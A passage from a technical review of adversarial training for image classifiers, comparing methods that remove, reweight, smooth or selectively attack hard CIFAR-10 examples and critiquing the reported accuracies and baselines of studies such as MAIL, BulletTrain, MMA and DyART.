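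Timing alone doesn't establish the cause, so Liu and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 images each. Training on the easiest 10,000 produced no robust overfitting. Adversarial training on the hardest 10,000 failed, with worse overfitting than on a random selection, although ordinary training on hard images still gave reasonable test accuracy. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the estimated upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as on the easiest. Such bounds can be very loose, but if the true constants differ in the same direction, a given logit margin guarantees less distance to the decision boundary in the network trained on hard images.

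### Removing the hardest images

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* measures difficulty by counting how often the network misclassifies each clean image during training. In its main experiment, a large network trained on all of CIFAR-10 until epoch 90, just before the first cut in the learning rate, and then on the images left after removing either the hardest 10,000 or the easiest 10,000. Other networks trained on only one of those two groups. The paper measures robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a strong attack designed to need less computation than AutoAttack.

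| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| All but the easiest 10,000 | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| All but the hardest 10,000 | 84.70 | 53.36 |
| Only the easiest 10,000 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| Only the hardest 10,000 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

Removing a fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. A higher multiplier in TRADES can make a similar trade, so this isn't necessarily a net improvement. The last row is more striking, because random guessing would give 10%. Ordinary training on the same 10,000 images gave 77.60% accuracy on clean test images, almost the same as the 78.46% from the easiest 10,000. Most of the hard images must therefore have usable labels, but what the network learns from them doesn't hold up under attack.

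The paper concludes that adversarial training fits hard images mainly by memorising their labels. Networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images when trained on them, but 0% when those images were left out of the training set. Part of this gap comes from how the experiment selected the images, since an image counts as hard because networks keep getting it wrong. Easy images did much better when left out, but the selection would also produce that result, since they count as easy because networks usually get them right.

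An experiment with random labels avoids this problem. Replacing the labels of the hardest 5,000 images with random ones lowered clean accuracy from 86.82% to 82.31%, but robust accuracy only from 46.07% to 45.67%. Removing the images instead raised robust accuracy to 48.81%. The correct labels of these images thus contributed almost nothing to robustness. (These figures are lower than those in the table because they come from the end of a longer training run, after robust overfitting had set in.)

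Part of the gain from removing hard examples may come from differences between classes. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% of all images raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%. Hard images are concentrated in a few classes, mostly animals, so removing the hardest images overall leaves fewer images of those classes to train on. This can't explain the whole gain, because Liu and colleagues balanced their groups by class and still found large differences.

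### Robust, non-robust and memorised features

The paper explains its results with a model of a two-class problem. Examples can have the following features, where ε is the perturbation bound:

- A robust feature has mean η for one class and −η for the other. Since η is larger than ε, an attack can weaken this feature but can't reverse its mean.
- Non-robust features have smaller means, βη and −βη, with βη below ε. An attack can reverse them.
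- A memorised feature occurs only in hard examples. It is as strong as the robust feature in training, but only as strong as a non-robust one on new data.

Normal examples have the robust feature and hard examples don't. Both have the non-robust features, but adversarial training gives these a weight of zero, because under attack they point to the wrong class. With m normal and n hard examples, the other two weights are

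$$w_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{memorised}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

Adding hard examples therefore moves weight from the robust feature to the memorised one. The paper proves that accuracy on normal test examples then falls, with and without an attack. Clean accuracy on new hard examples rises, but robust accuracy on them falls.

The theorems depend heavily on their definition of a hard example, under which nothing learned from one withstands an attack on new data. They also require the classifier to have a non-zero bias, a constant added to the score. If η − ε is 1 and the bias is 0.5, raising n from zero to m lowers robust accuracy on normal examples from 81.2% to 78.6%. With a bias of zero, it stays at 84.1% for any n, because shrinking the robust feature's weight doesn't change the sign of the score. The two classes in the model are mirror images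 of each other, so zero is the natural bias. The model does explain the below-chance result without any bias, because a network that has learned only the memorised feature relies on something that an attack can reverse.

Another theorem in the paper applies directly to margins, because it defines a hard example as one near the boundary of a linear classifier. The size of the cross-entropy gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p_y. For two examples with logit margins of 1 and 4, this factor is 0.27 and 0.02. If an attack lowers both margins by 1, the factors become 0.50 and 0.05, so the gap between the hard and the easy example grows from 0.25 to 0.45.

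Measurements on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. As the bound increased, the average distance between the network's probabilities and the correct answer grew a lot for hard images and very little for easy ones. This is evidence against GAIRAT's blocking effect, because adversarial training seems to give hard images more relative influence than ordinary training does, not less.

### Smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty

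Cross-entropy normally compares the network's output with a one-hot label, which assigns probability 1 to the given class and 0 to the rest. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of such labels. Label smoothing lowers the target for the given class and divides the remainder among the others. *Regularizing Hard Examples* makes the amount depend on the image, in a method called difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS):

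$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

Here s_i is the image's difficulty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, λ_i is the target for its given class, and λ is the target for the hardest image. On CIFAR-10 λ is 0.5, so an image with a difficulty of 0.4 has a target of 0.8 for its given class and about 0.02 for each of the other nine. For the hardest image, the loss is lowest at a logit margin of about 2.2 and rises if the margin grows beyond that. With a one-hot label, a larger margin would always reduce the loss.

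Giving hard images less weight doesn't have this effect. It slows their fitting down, but the loss still rewards ever larger margins. The paper compares the two approaches and several others on CIFAR-10, using A³ for robust accuracy:

| Change | Clean, AT | Robust, AT | Clean, TRADES | Robust, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 | 85.66 | 54.08 |
| Remove the hardest 10% | 86.44 | 52.56 | 84.07 | 54.64 |
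| Smooth all labels equally | 86.96 | 51.99 | 86.32 | 54.02 |
| Lower the weights of hard images | 86.10 | 53.20 | 84.63 | 54.88 |
| DPLS | 87.13 | 54.03 | 85.36 | 55.19 |

With ordinary adversarial training, DPLS raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Smoothing all images equally, at about the same average strength, added only 0.2 points, so most of the benefit comes from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. DPLS also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10. But on SVHN, accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD and only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³. The paper acknowledges that this gap looks like gradient masking.

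The paper combines DPLS with only one existing reweighting method, MART. DPLS raised MART's robust accuracy from 52.19% to 52.84% when the difficulty scores came from the MART network itself, and to about 53.2% when they came from a TRADES network. The paper suggests that MART's own weights distort the scores. It does not run this test for GAIRAT or MAIL.

Reducing the weight on hard examples can also do serious harm. Liu and colleagues weight each image by p_y(x′), the true class's probability under attack. In their experiments with a faster form of adversarial training, this gave 46.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.48% for the published method they modified. But when *Regularizing Hard Examples* applied their code to standard adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 21.93%.

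Their rule gives the most influence to attacked images of medium difficulty, not the easiest ones. Multiplying their weight by the gradient's factor of 1 − p_y(x′) gives p_y(x′)(1 − p_y(x′)), which is largest at a probability of 0.5 and close to zero at both extremes. Images the network can't yet classify therefore have little effect on training, which may be why the rule fails in some settings.

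### The case against easy images

Yu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They grouped images by their current loss under attack and found that removing small-loss images from the start of training eliminated robust overfitting, while removing large-loss images from epoch 100 onwards did not.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an image with a small current loss can still have a high accumulated difficulty. Yu and colleagues traced the overfitting mainly to images whose loss became small only after the learning rate was cut. Some of those are presumably hard images that the network had just memorised. Liu and colleagues would call such an image hard because of its history, and Yu and colleagues would count it among the small-loss images, but in both cases the damage comes from fitting it too closely.

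The remedy of Yu and colleagues also differs from GAIRAT's. They keep the small-loss images, because discarding data has its own drawbacks, and try to raise the loss on them. One version scales the small losses up, which gives those images more influence, whereas GAIRAT would give them less.

### Atypical and mislabelled images

Some hard images are unusual members of their class. Xu and colleagues call a training image atypical if networks tend to classify it correctly only when it is in the training set. By their threshold, about 40% of CIFAR-100's training images are atypical. During adversarial training, clean accuracy on test images similar to these rose to about 40%, but accuracy under attack stayed near 10%.

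Training on atypical images also did harm in another comparison. A ResNet-18 trained only on typical images classified 92% of typical test images correctly, and 52% under attack. Adding all the atypical images lowered these figures to 85% and 44%, even though it made the training set much larger. Xu and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that memorises that image may confuse plates with apples.

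Their method lowers the weight of an atypical image that the model misclassifies under PGD to e^(−αq), where q is the highest probability of any wrong class. Suppose the attacked image has probability 0.1 for its true class and 0.8 for the most likely wrong class. With α = 2, its weight is 0.20. MAIL-AT would give the same image, whose margin is −0.7, a raw weight of 0.88, close to the maximum of 1. The full method, which includes another loss term, improved clean accuracy by 2.4 points over ordinary adversarial training but left accuracy under PGD unchanged at 27.4%. In the same comparison, GAIRAT, which gives large weights to vulnerable images, had 8.2% accuracy under PGD on atypical test images, barely above the 7.7% of ordinary adversarial training.

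Wrong labels are a more serious risk outside carefully checked benchmarks. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave 20% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and adversarially trained a network on the resulting dataset. Correctly labelled images around a mislabelled one kept the network's prediction close to the true class, so PGD needed few or no steps to move the prediction away from the wrong label. The step count separated correct from incorrect labels better than the loss did. They therefore treated a low count together with a high loss as a sign that a label needed replacing.

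GAIRAT gives its largest weights to images with these low counts, even when they are outliers. Zhu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on GAIRAT, state that it assumes correct labels. If 2% of the labels were wrong, and nearly all the weight went to the 30% of images with the lowest counts, the wrong labels could make up almost 7% of the weighted training data.

Checking the original labels may not be enough. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that a perturbation can change what an image shows, while training keeps the clean image's label. A label that is correct for the clean image can then be partly wrong for the attacked one, probably more often when the image is ambiguous.

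But label noise isn't always harmful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *NoiLin*, suggest deliberately adding wrong labels to improve adversarial training. If a method redraws such labels at random every epoch, they act on average like label smoothing, whereas a fixed wrong label with a large weight pushes the network toward the same mistake every time.

### How far this contradicts margin weighting

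A difficulty score adds up a model's errors on an image over many epochs, whereas a margin is measured at a single point in training. PGD may fool the model on an image near the boundary in one epoch and fail in the next, which gives the image a middling difficulty score. Such images seem to be useful in training. On CIFAR-10, removing more than about the hardest 20% of images began to lower robust accuracy again, and Liu and colleagues found that adding progressively harder images helped as long as training stopped early. The evidence that the hardest images do harm therefore doesn't apply to every image with a small margin.

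A weight that always rises as the margin falls doesn't separate mislabelled images from atypical ones. A clear picture of a dog labelled "cat" might have a margin of −0.85 epoch after epoch. MAIL-AT's raw weight for it is 0.97, about 145 times the weight of an image with a margin of 0. Atypical images also get high weights until the network memorises them.

MAIL-TRADES is less exposed to this problem. Its raw weight for the mislabelled dog is only 1.7 times that of an image at a tie, and the weight applies only to the KL term, so it doesn't push the network's answer toward "cat". This may be one reason MAIL-TRADES held up under AutoAttack when MAIL-AT did not, but nobody has tested it.

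Leaving misclassified images unattacked greatly reduced robustness in the experiment behind MART. But those images stayed in the training set in their clean form, and a network can learn non-robust features from clean images. The experiment therefore supports attacking hard images if they are in the training set at all, but it doesn't show that they should get extra weight.

In published results for ordinary adversarial training, lowering the weights of hard images has worked better than raising them. Lowering them gained 1.4 points under A³, while MAIL-AT, which raises them, lost 1.4 points under AutoAttack on a similar network. The results for TRADES are more puzzling because both approaches helped slightly. Lowering the weights gained 0.8 points and MAIL-TRADES, which raises them, gained 0.5, though both lost clean accuracy. Such small gains from opposite rules suggest that, with TRADES,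 the direction of the weighting matters less than other effects of changing the loss.

### Checking the largest weights

Training already computes the margin weights, so anyone using them can check which images get the most weight. Averaging each image's weight over the epochs after burn-in separates images that are always on the wrong side of the decision boundary from those that cross back and forth. The few hundred images with the highest averages are worth inspecting class by class, especially those for which the network keeps predicting the same class other than the label. A person can then judge whether the label is wrong, the image is ambiguous, or the network is mistaken.

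If the dataset is too large to inspect, a researcher can roughly estimate how much extra weight the method gives to wrongly labelled images by changing 1% of the labels at random, training as usual, and adding up the weight that those images receive. If they receive 5% of the total, their average weight is five times that of the whole dataset.

A cap is easy to add, for example by treating every margin below −0.4 as −0.4. In the earlier worked batch, with margins of 0.6, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.8, this changes MAIL-AT's last two weights from 0.88 and 3.11 to 1.99 each. The image with the lowest margin no longer dominates, but it still has about twice the average weight, so a cap may not be enough if its label is wrong. Alternatives include removing suspect images or smoothing their labels, and all of these can be compared with unweighted training using the test protocol for weighted networks. The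 results should include accuracy for each class, because a rule that gives hard images less weight could raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on cats.

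## Choosing which examples to attack

A margin can also be used to choose which images PGD attacks. Training with a ten-step attack takes eleven forward-backward passes per image, ten for the attack and one to update the network, while ordinary training takes one. Selective adversarial training saves computation by attacking only some of the images in each batch and training on the others unaltered.

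### Attack steps where they help

*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the idea, divides images into three groups. Outliers are images the network misclassifies even without an attack, boundary images are those it misclassifies only when they are attacked, and robust images are those it classifies correctly either way. Hua, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, leaving one group at a time unattacked. Attacking every image gave 90.6% robust accuracy, but without attacks on the boundary images, it stayed below 40%. Leaving the robust images unattacked lowered robust accuracy by at least 1.4 points, and leaving the outliers unattacked raised it by about a point at best.

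Finding the true groups requires an attack on every image, so BulletTrain predicts them from the network's output on the clean image. Its score is the variance of the class probabilities, which is low when several classes have similar probabilities, made negative if the network's answer is wrong. Images with negative scores count as outliers, those with the lowest positive scores as boundary images, and the rest as robust. BulletTrain adjusts the cut-off between the last two groups based on the robust accuracy in recent batches.

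With TRADES on CIFAR-10, BulletTrain used ten PGD steps on boundary images, two on robust images and none on outliers. Training was 2.2 times as fast as with full attacks on every image, and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 56.61% to 56.35%. Using two steps for every image made training 3.0 times as fast but lowered accuracy to 50.56%. A version of BulletTrain with three steps for boundary images was equally fast and reached 55.93%. Hua and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack or try giving the longer attacks to randomly chosen images.

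Leaving outliers unattacked seems to contradict the experiment behind MART, in which not attacking misclassified images greatly reduced robustness. The results may differ because that experiment fixed the set of unattacked images in advance, whereas BulletTrain starts attacking an image once the network classifies it correctly.

### Sampling by inverse margin

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (December 2025) uses the logit margin directly. For each batch of B images, the method works as follows:

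1. Compute the logit margin of every clean image.
2. Weight each image by the inverse of its absolute margin.
3. Draw a quarter of the batch at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. Attack the chosen images with ten steps of PGD.
5. Update the network with a loss that combines the attacked images and all the clean ones.

As a short burn-in, step 3 ignores the weights for the first two epochs. If S is the set of chosen images, the loss is

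$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i') \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

The first term averages over a quarter of the batch, so with λ = 1, each attacked image counts four times as much as each clean one.

Because the rule uses the margin's absolute value, a badly misclassified image with a margin of −5 gets a weight of only 0.2, while an image with a margin of 0.1 gets a weight of 10. Few attacks therefore go to mislabelled images, although their wrong labels still count fully in the clean term.

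The rule also avoids the scale problem of probability margins. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten divides every weight by ten, which leaves the sampling probabilities practically unchanged.

The paper reports these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Images attacked in each batch | No attack | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| All | 78.73 | 38.02 |
| A random quarter | 71.28 | 30.23 |
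| A quarter, by gradient | 73.48 | 32.19 |
| A quarter, by margin | 79.32 | 40.25 |

The gradient version favours images whose loss gradient points in the same direction as the batch average. Choosing by margin did 8 points better than the gradient version, 10 points better than random choice, and slightly better than attacking every image.

Training took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a saving of 22%, though the paper calls this nearly a twofold reduction. The number of passes suggests that a much larger saving was possible. The total falls from 11 rounds per image to an average of 3.75, with 2.5 for attacking a quarter of the images and 1.25 for the two loss terms.

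The accuracy figures are also open to doubt. The paper lists AutoAttack in its setup but gives no results for it. The undefended network kept 11.55% accuracy under attack, whereas a properly run PGD attack at 8/255 normally brings such a network close to zero. The attack may therefore have been weak, which would make all the robust accuracies too high.

The fully attacked network is also a poor baseline. It scores 38.02%, whereas a ResNet-18 given ordinary adversarial training in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scored 50.34% under 100-step PGD, a longer attack, and 46.74% under AutoAttack. Beating the fully attacked network therefore doesn't show that selection can replace well-tuned full training.

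### A rerun against random choice

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (October 2026) reran the margin rule on four datasets, with three training runs per method. The table gives average accuracy under 50-step PGD. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

| Selection | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
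| All images | 93.86 | 36.09 | 14.21 | 8.81 |
| Random, 30% | 91.66 | 31.00 | 8.73 | 7.83 |
| Random, 20% | 91.82 | 31.95 | 10.22 | 8.79 |
| Margin, 30% | 92.32 | 31.46 | 13.37 | 6.05 |
| Margin, 20% | 91.60 | 31.92 | 12.83 | 5.85 |
| Loss, 30% | 93.35 | 32.21 | 13.23 | 7.39 |
| Loss, 20% | 89.19 | 29.52 | 13.21 | 7.72 |
| Augmentation score, 30% | 93.74 | 37.85 | 18.74 | 13.70 |
| Augmentation score, 20% | 93.52 | 38.49 | 18.27 | 12.90 |

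On CIFAR-10, the ten-point advantage over random choice disappeared. The margin rule scored half a point higher at 30% and about the same at 20%, with standard deviations of up to a point. It scored 2.6 to 4.6 points higher than random choice on CIFAR-100 but 1.8 to 2.9 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. It scored below full training on every dataset.

The margin rule also didn't save time. Training on CIFAR-10 took 98.61 minutes when the rule chose 30% of each batch to attack, compared with 18.73 minutes when every example was attacked. Computing the margins takes at most one extra forward pass, which can't explain a fivefold slowdown. An inefficient implementation is a more likely cause, so the accuracy results are a better reason than the training time to doubt the rule.

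### Change under augmentation

The same paper proposes its own score. It starts from the steep-slope counterexample, in which a confident input lies right next to the boundary, and argues that a selection rule should examine an image's surroundings. For each image x, the method makes an altered copy x̃ that keeps the label, using random flips, shifts, changes of shape and erased patches. It then divides the change in the logits z by the change in the image:

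$$s(x) = \frac{\|z(x) - z(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 + \eta}$$

Here η is a small constant. PGD attacks the 20% or 30% of the batch with the highest scores, and the network trains on the other images unaltered.

This method had the highest robust accuracy of all the selective methods on every dataset, and it beat full training on all but MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it took 16.13 minutes at 20%, 14% less than full training. The reported saving of more than half on CIFAR-100 is doubtful. The two datasets have the same number of images of the same size, and the method took about 16 minutes on both, but full training took 18.73 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 36.63 on CIFAR-100. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

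The score's theoretical support is weaker than its empirical results. The paper's proof that the score can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant requires the altered copy to lie within a small distance of the original, but flips and shifts usually move an image much further. If a flip changes the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance is at least 11. An attack limited to 8/255 per pixel value can move the image by at most 1.7. The score therefore measures an average slope over a long distance, which may differ greatly from the steepest slope nearby.

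The score also leaves out the margin. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 10 and a score of 2, and another a margin of 1 and a score of 1. The method would attack the first image before the second. But if the scores were the slopes toward the boundary, the distances would be 5 and 1, so the second image would be much more vulnerable. Dividing the margin by the score would be closer to the first-order estimate of distance. The score also rises when all the logits increase by the same amount, even though this leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

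The paper checks that the scores vary between images and that the chosen images come from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, but it doesn't compare the scores with distances to the boundary. Its only attack is 50-step PGD, so a test with AutoAttack is still needed. The fully attacked CIFAR-10 network scored just 36.09%, so it is another weak baseline. The gain may also depend on the loss, because the augmentation method gives each attacked image a weight of 1/B, whereas the published margin method uses 4/B when attacking a quarter of the batch. Unless the rerun used the same loss for both, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

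### Selection by loss and by entropy

The rows for selection by loss use a method from *Adversarial training with informed data selection* (Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, 2023). The method attacks every image, pools the clean and attacked versions, and updates the network using only those with the highest cross-entropy. This saves part of the computation for one backward pass but none of the computation for the attack. With 20-step PGD and half of the pool selected, training time fell by 2%, from 20,200 seconds to 19,771.

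Selecting images by high loss also tends to pick the ones the network gets most badly wrong, and the inverse margin rule mostly avoids these. In the rerun on CIFAR-10, reducing the selected share from 30% to 20% lowered accuracy on clean images from 71.69% to 44.66%. This is consistent with the evidence that training on only the hardest images is harmful.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes:

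$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

High entropy doesn't always mean that an image is close to the decision boundary. Class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04, although only the first image is on the boundary.

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, ranked images by the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions, averaged over its training, and then attacked only a fixed set of images throughout adversarial training. Unlike the other studies of selection, theirs used AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5, attacking the 10,000 images with the highest entropy gave 59.1% robust accuracy. Attacking 25,000 gave 66.3%, which is within 2.7 percentage points of the 69.0% from attacking all 50,000.

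Attacking randomly chosen images worked about as well as attacking those with the highest entropy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Attacking those with the lowest entropy did much worse. Losch and colleagues conjecture that closeness to the boundary plays a "subordinate role" and that the diversity of the attacked images matters more. Replacing entropy with BulletTrain's signed variance hardly helped. With 25,000 attacked images on CIFAR-100, entropy gave 38.0% and signed variance gave 38.1%.

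Choosing only the hardest images to attack can also fail completely. When Losch and colleagues switched to the maximum norm and attacked only the hardest tenth of the images, robust accuracy fell to 0% on both CIFAR datasets. This did not happen when they attacked a random tenth or the easiest tenth. The inverse margin rule draws images at random with unequal probabilities, so it at least mixes some easier images into every batch.

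### How much the nearest images matter

An experiment in *Robust Alignment* casts further doubt on the value of attacking the images closest to the boundary. It selected correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that an attack could cause the network to misclassify with a perturbation of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual bound. Weakening the training attacks on these images to 0.8/255, or leaving them out entirely, hardly changed the network's robustness, whereas weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced it.

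This result conflicts less with BulletTrain than it seems. BulletTrain's boundary group includes every correctly classified image that the attack can break within the full bound, so an image at a distance of 5/255 is a boundary image in BulletTrain but not in *Robust Alignment*. The group within 0.8/255 is also probably small, and sparing a small group the full attack would have little effect regardless of how far its images were from the boundary. Still, the inverse margin rule gives its highest weights to the images nearest a tie between classes, and those images may least need a full attack.

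Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, go further and discard the hard images altogether. They measure difficulty by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image, averaged over the training of an ordinary network, and keep only the images with the lowest values. With TRADES on 60% of CIFAR-10, this gave 48.01% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.27% for a random 60%. On 20% of CIFAR-100, the figures were 19.90% and 14.05%. (The column labelled "AA" in their results stands for adversarial accuracy, not AutoAttack.)

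Easy images were the best choice in the study by Ramesh and colleagues but the worst in the study by Losch and colleagues. This may be because Ramesh and colleagues remove the hard images, whereas Losch and colleagues keep them in training without attacking them. A network can learn non-robust features from these unattacked images.

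## Increasing input-space distance directly

Reweighting and selection use an estimate of distance to decide how to treat each image during training. Another approach is to include the distance itself in the loss, so that gradient descent increases it. This requires the gradient of the distance with respect to the network's parameters, but an attack such as FAB returns only the distance for the current parameters.

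### First-order margin loss and MMA

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, used the first-order estimate of distance. For each rival class, they penalise an image by the amount its estimated distance falls short of a target. The estimate divides by a slope that also depends on the network's parameters. Differentiating the slope requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory, so they recompute it at every step but treat it as a constant in the update. Training then takes only 20% to 60% longer than usual. But in the linear example with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, scaling up the weights and b by the same factor leaves the distance unchanged, while an update with a constant slope treats it as an increase in distance. Some of the training may therefore go into enlarging the logits.

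The tests used only a one-step attack and an iterated version of it. On ImageNet, at a bound of 0.1, the margin loss raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 33% to 44%. An undefended network should not keep 33% accuracy at three times the usual CIFAR-10 bound, so the attack was probably weak.

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) search for the boundary instead of extrapolating to it. They prove that, given a suitable step size, lowering the loss at the boundary point nearest an image increases the image's distance to the boundary. To find such a point, MMA (max-margin adversarial training) runs PGD with the image's last estimated distance as the perturbation bound. It then searches along the line from the clean image through PGD's result for the point where the predicted class changes. The network trains on this boundary image if its distance from the clean image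 is below a limit d_max. Training on boundary images alone made the loss so flat that it became hard to find the boundary with PGD, so MMA also trains on the clean images.

The same paper explains why training with a fixed bound may not move the most vulnerable images farther from the boundary. If an image is 12/255 from the boundary, lowering the worst loss within 8/255 raises a lower bound on its distance. If it is only 2/255 away, the attacked image is well past the boundary, so lowering the loss there raises only an upper bound, and the boundary may move closer. Ding and colleagues measured the distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after training against Euclidean perturbations. With a fixed bound of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA.

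MMA keeps high clean accuracy even when its margin limit, d_max, is set far too high. With d_max at 32/255, its clean accuracy was 84.36%, whereas that of adversarial training with a fixed bound of 24/255 fell to 10.90%, about chance. But MMA's robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 47.18% under a combination of PGD and transferred attacks, 0.7 points above adversarial training and 5.7 below TRADES.

### The speed of the boundary

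Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, start from the rate at which each image's distance changes during training. Let R be the distance from an image to its nearest boundary point x̂, and φ the logit margin. If the parameters θ change continuously over time t, the speed of the boundary relative to the image is

$$s = \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

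A positive speed means that the boundary is moving away from the image. The numerator is the rate at which the parameter change raises the logit margin at x̂, and the denominator is the slope of the logit margin at x̂ with respect to the pixels. The formula follows from the logit margin always being zero on the boundary. If a parameter change raises the margin at x̂, the boundary moves outward to where the margin is zero again, and a steeper slope makes that distance shorter.

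In the linear example, the score at x is 1.4 and the Euclidean distance is 0.28. Raising b by 0.1 raises the score at the old boundary point from 0 to 0.1. The slope is 5, so the boundary moves 0.02 farther away, and the new distance is 1.5/5 = 0.30. Multiplying all the weights and b by 1.1 makes the logits larger but leaves the score at the boundary point at zero, so the formula gives a speed of zero.

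It also works for the maximum norm, which isn't smooth and which Ding and colleagues' exact expression doesn't cover. x̂ only has to be nearer to the image than the boundary points around it. But if another part of the boundary becomes the nearest, the speed at x̂ no longer describes how the image's distance to the boundary changes.

### Movement toward vulnerable images

Xu and colleagues used this formula to examine one step of adversarial training on a batch of CIFAR-10 images. They applied the step to two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one from ordinary training with no robust accuracy and one from adversarial training with 42% accuracy under PGD. They located the boundary points with 100 iterations of FAB and kept only those that passed a check for being locally nearest.

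Among the correctly classified images in the training batch that were within 8/255 of the boundary, the step moved the boundary toward 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second. A random change of parameters would move the boundary toward about half of them, so the step helped most of these vulnerable images, but it made a substantial minority more vulnerable.

This can happen because all images share the same parameters, so an update that lowers the average loss can raise the loss on some images. Even lowering an image's own loss doesn't guarantee a larger margin, as Ding and colleagues showed in their analysis of fixed bounds. *ExGrad* (2026) likewise notes that an update can reduce the loss while shrinking the margins of some adversarial examples.

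The percentages come from one batch per network and reflect only the direction of movement, not its size. Xu and colleagues also followed a whole training run, in which the share of vulnerable images with negative speed fell but never reached zero. Robust overfitting still appeared, so moving the boundary away from more of the training images evidently doesn't ensure robustness on new ones.

### A cost that favours short distances

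DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, assigns each distance a cost:

$$h(R) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R < r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss falls as the distance to the decision boundary grows, and it falls most steeply at short distances because it is convex below r₀. Images farther than r₀ from the boundary have no effect.

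A convex cost favours vulnerable images, which lie near the decision boundary. Suppose the cost falls twice as fast with distance for a near image as for a far one. An update that moves the boundary toward the near image can then lower the total cost only if the far image gains more than twice the distance that the near one loses. With a linear cost, any gain larger than the loss would be enough.

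The speed formula also gives the gradient of the cost:

$$\nabla_\theta h(R) = -\frac{e^{-\alpha R}}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q}\,\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x})$$

The fraction acts as an example weight. Its numerator is larger for images nearer the boundary, much like a margin weight. Its denominator gives more weight to images where the logit margin has a shallow slope at the boundary, because a small rise in the logit margin moves the boundary farther there. MMA omits this slope factor. DyART also differs from MAIL in that images the network misclassifies without an attack count only in the clean loss, because they have no distance to increase. A mislabelled image therefore does not affect the distance term until the network has memorised its label.

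In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, α is 3 and r₀ is 16/255. With these values, the numerator falls only from 1 to 0.83 over the whole range of distances, so even a twofold difference in slope has more effect than the distance. Xu and colleagues also tried other values of α, including zero, which makes the cost function linear. The table gives the results under AutoAttack for a large network, WRN-28-10, with the other settings unchanged.

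| α | Nearest image's numerator relative to the farthest | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 85.10 | 78.68 | 54.78 | 21.55 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 85.55 | 79.21 | 54.69 | 20.79 |
| 8 | 1.65 | 86.36 | 79.84 | 53.93 | 20.08 |

Putting more weight on images near the decision boundary raised accuracy on clean images and at the smallest bound, but lowered it at larger bounds. At 8/255, the linear cost function did as well as the convex one. DyART's benefit at the standard bound therefore doesn't seem to come from prioritising short distances.

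### The soft margin

To avoid computing a gradient for every class, as FAB does, DyART replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth approximation that combines all rivals:

$$\Phi(x) = z_y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j \ne y} e^{\beta z_j(x)}$$

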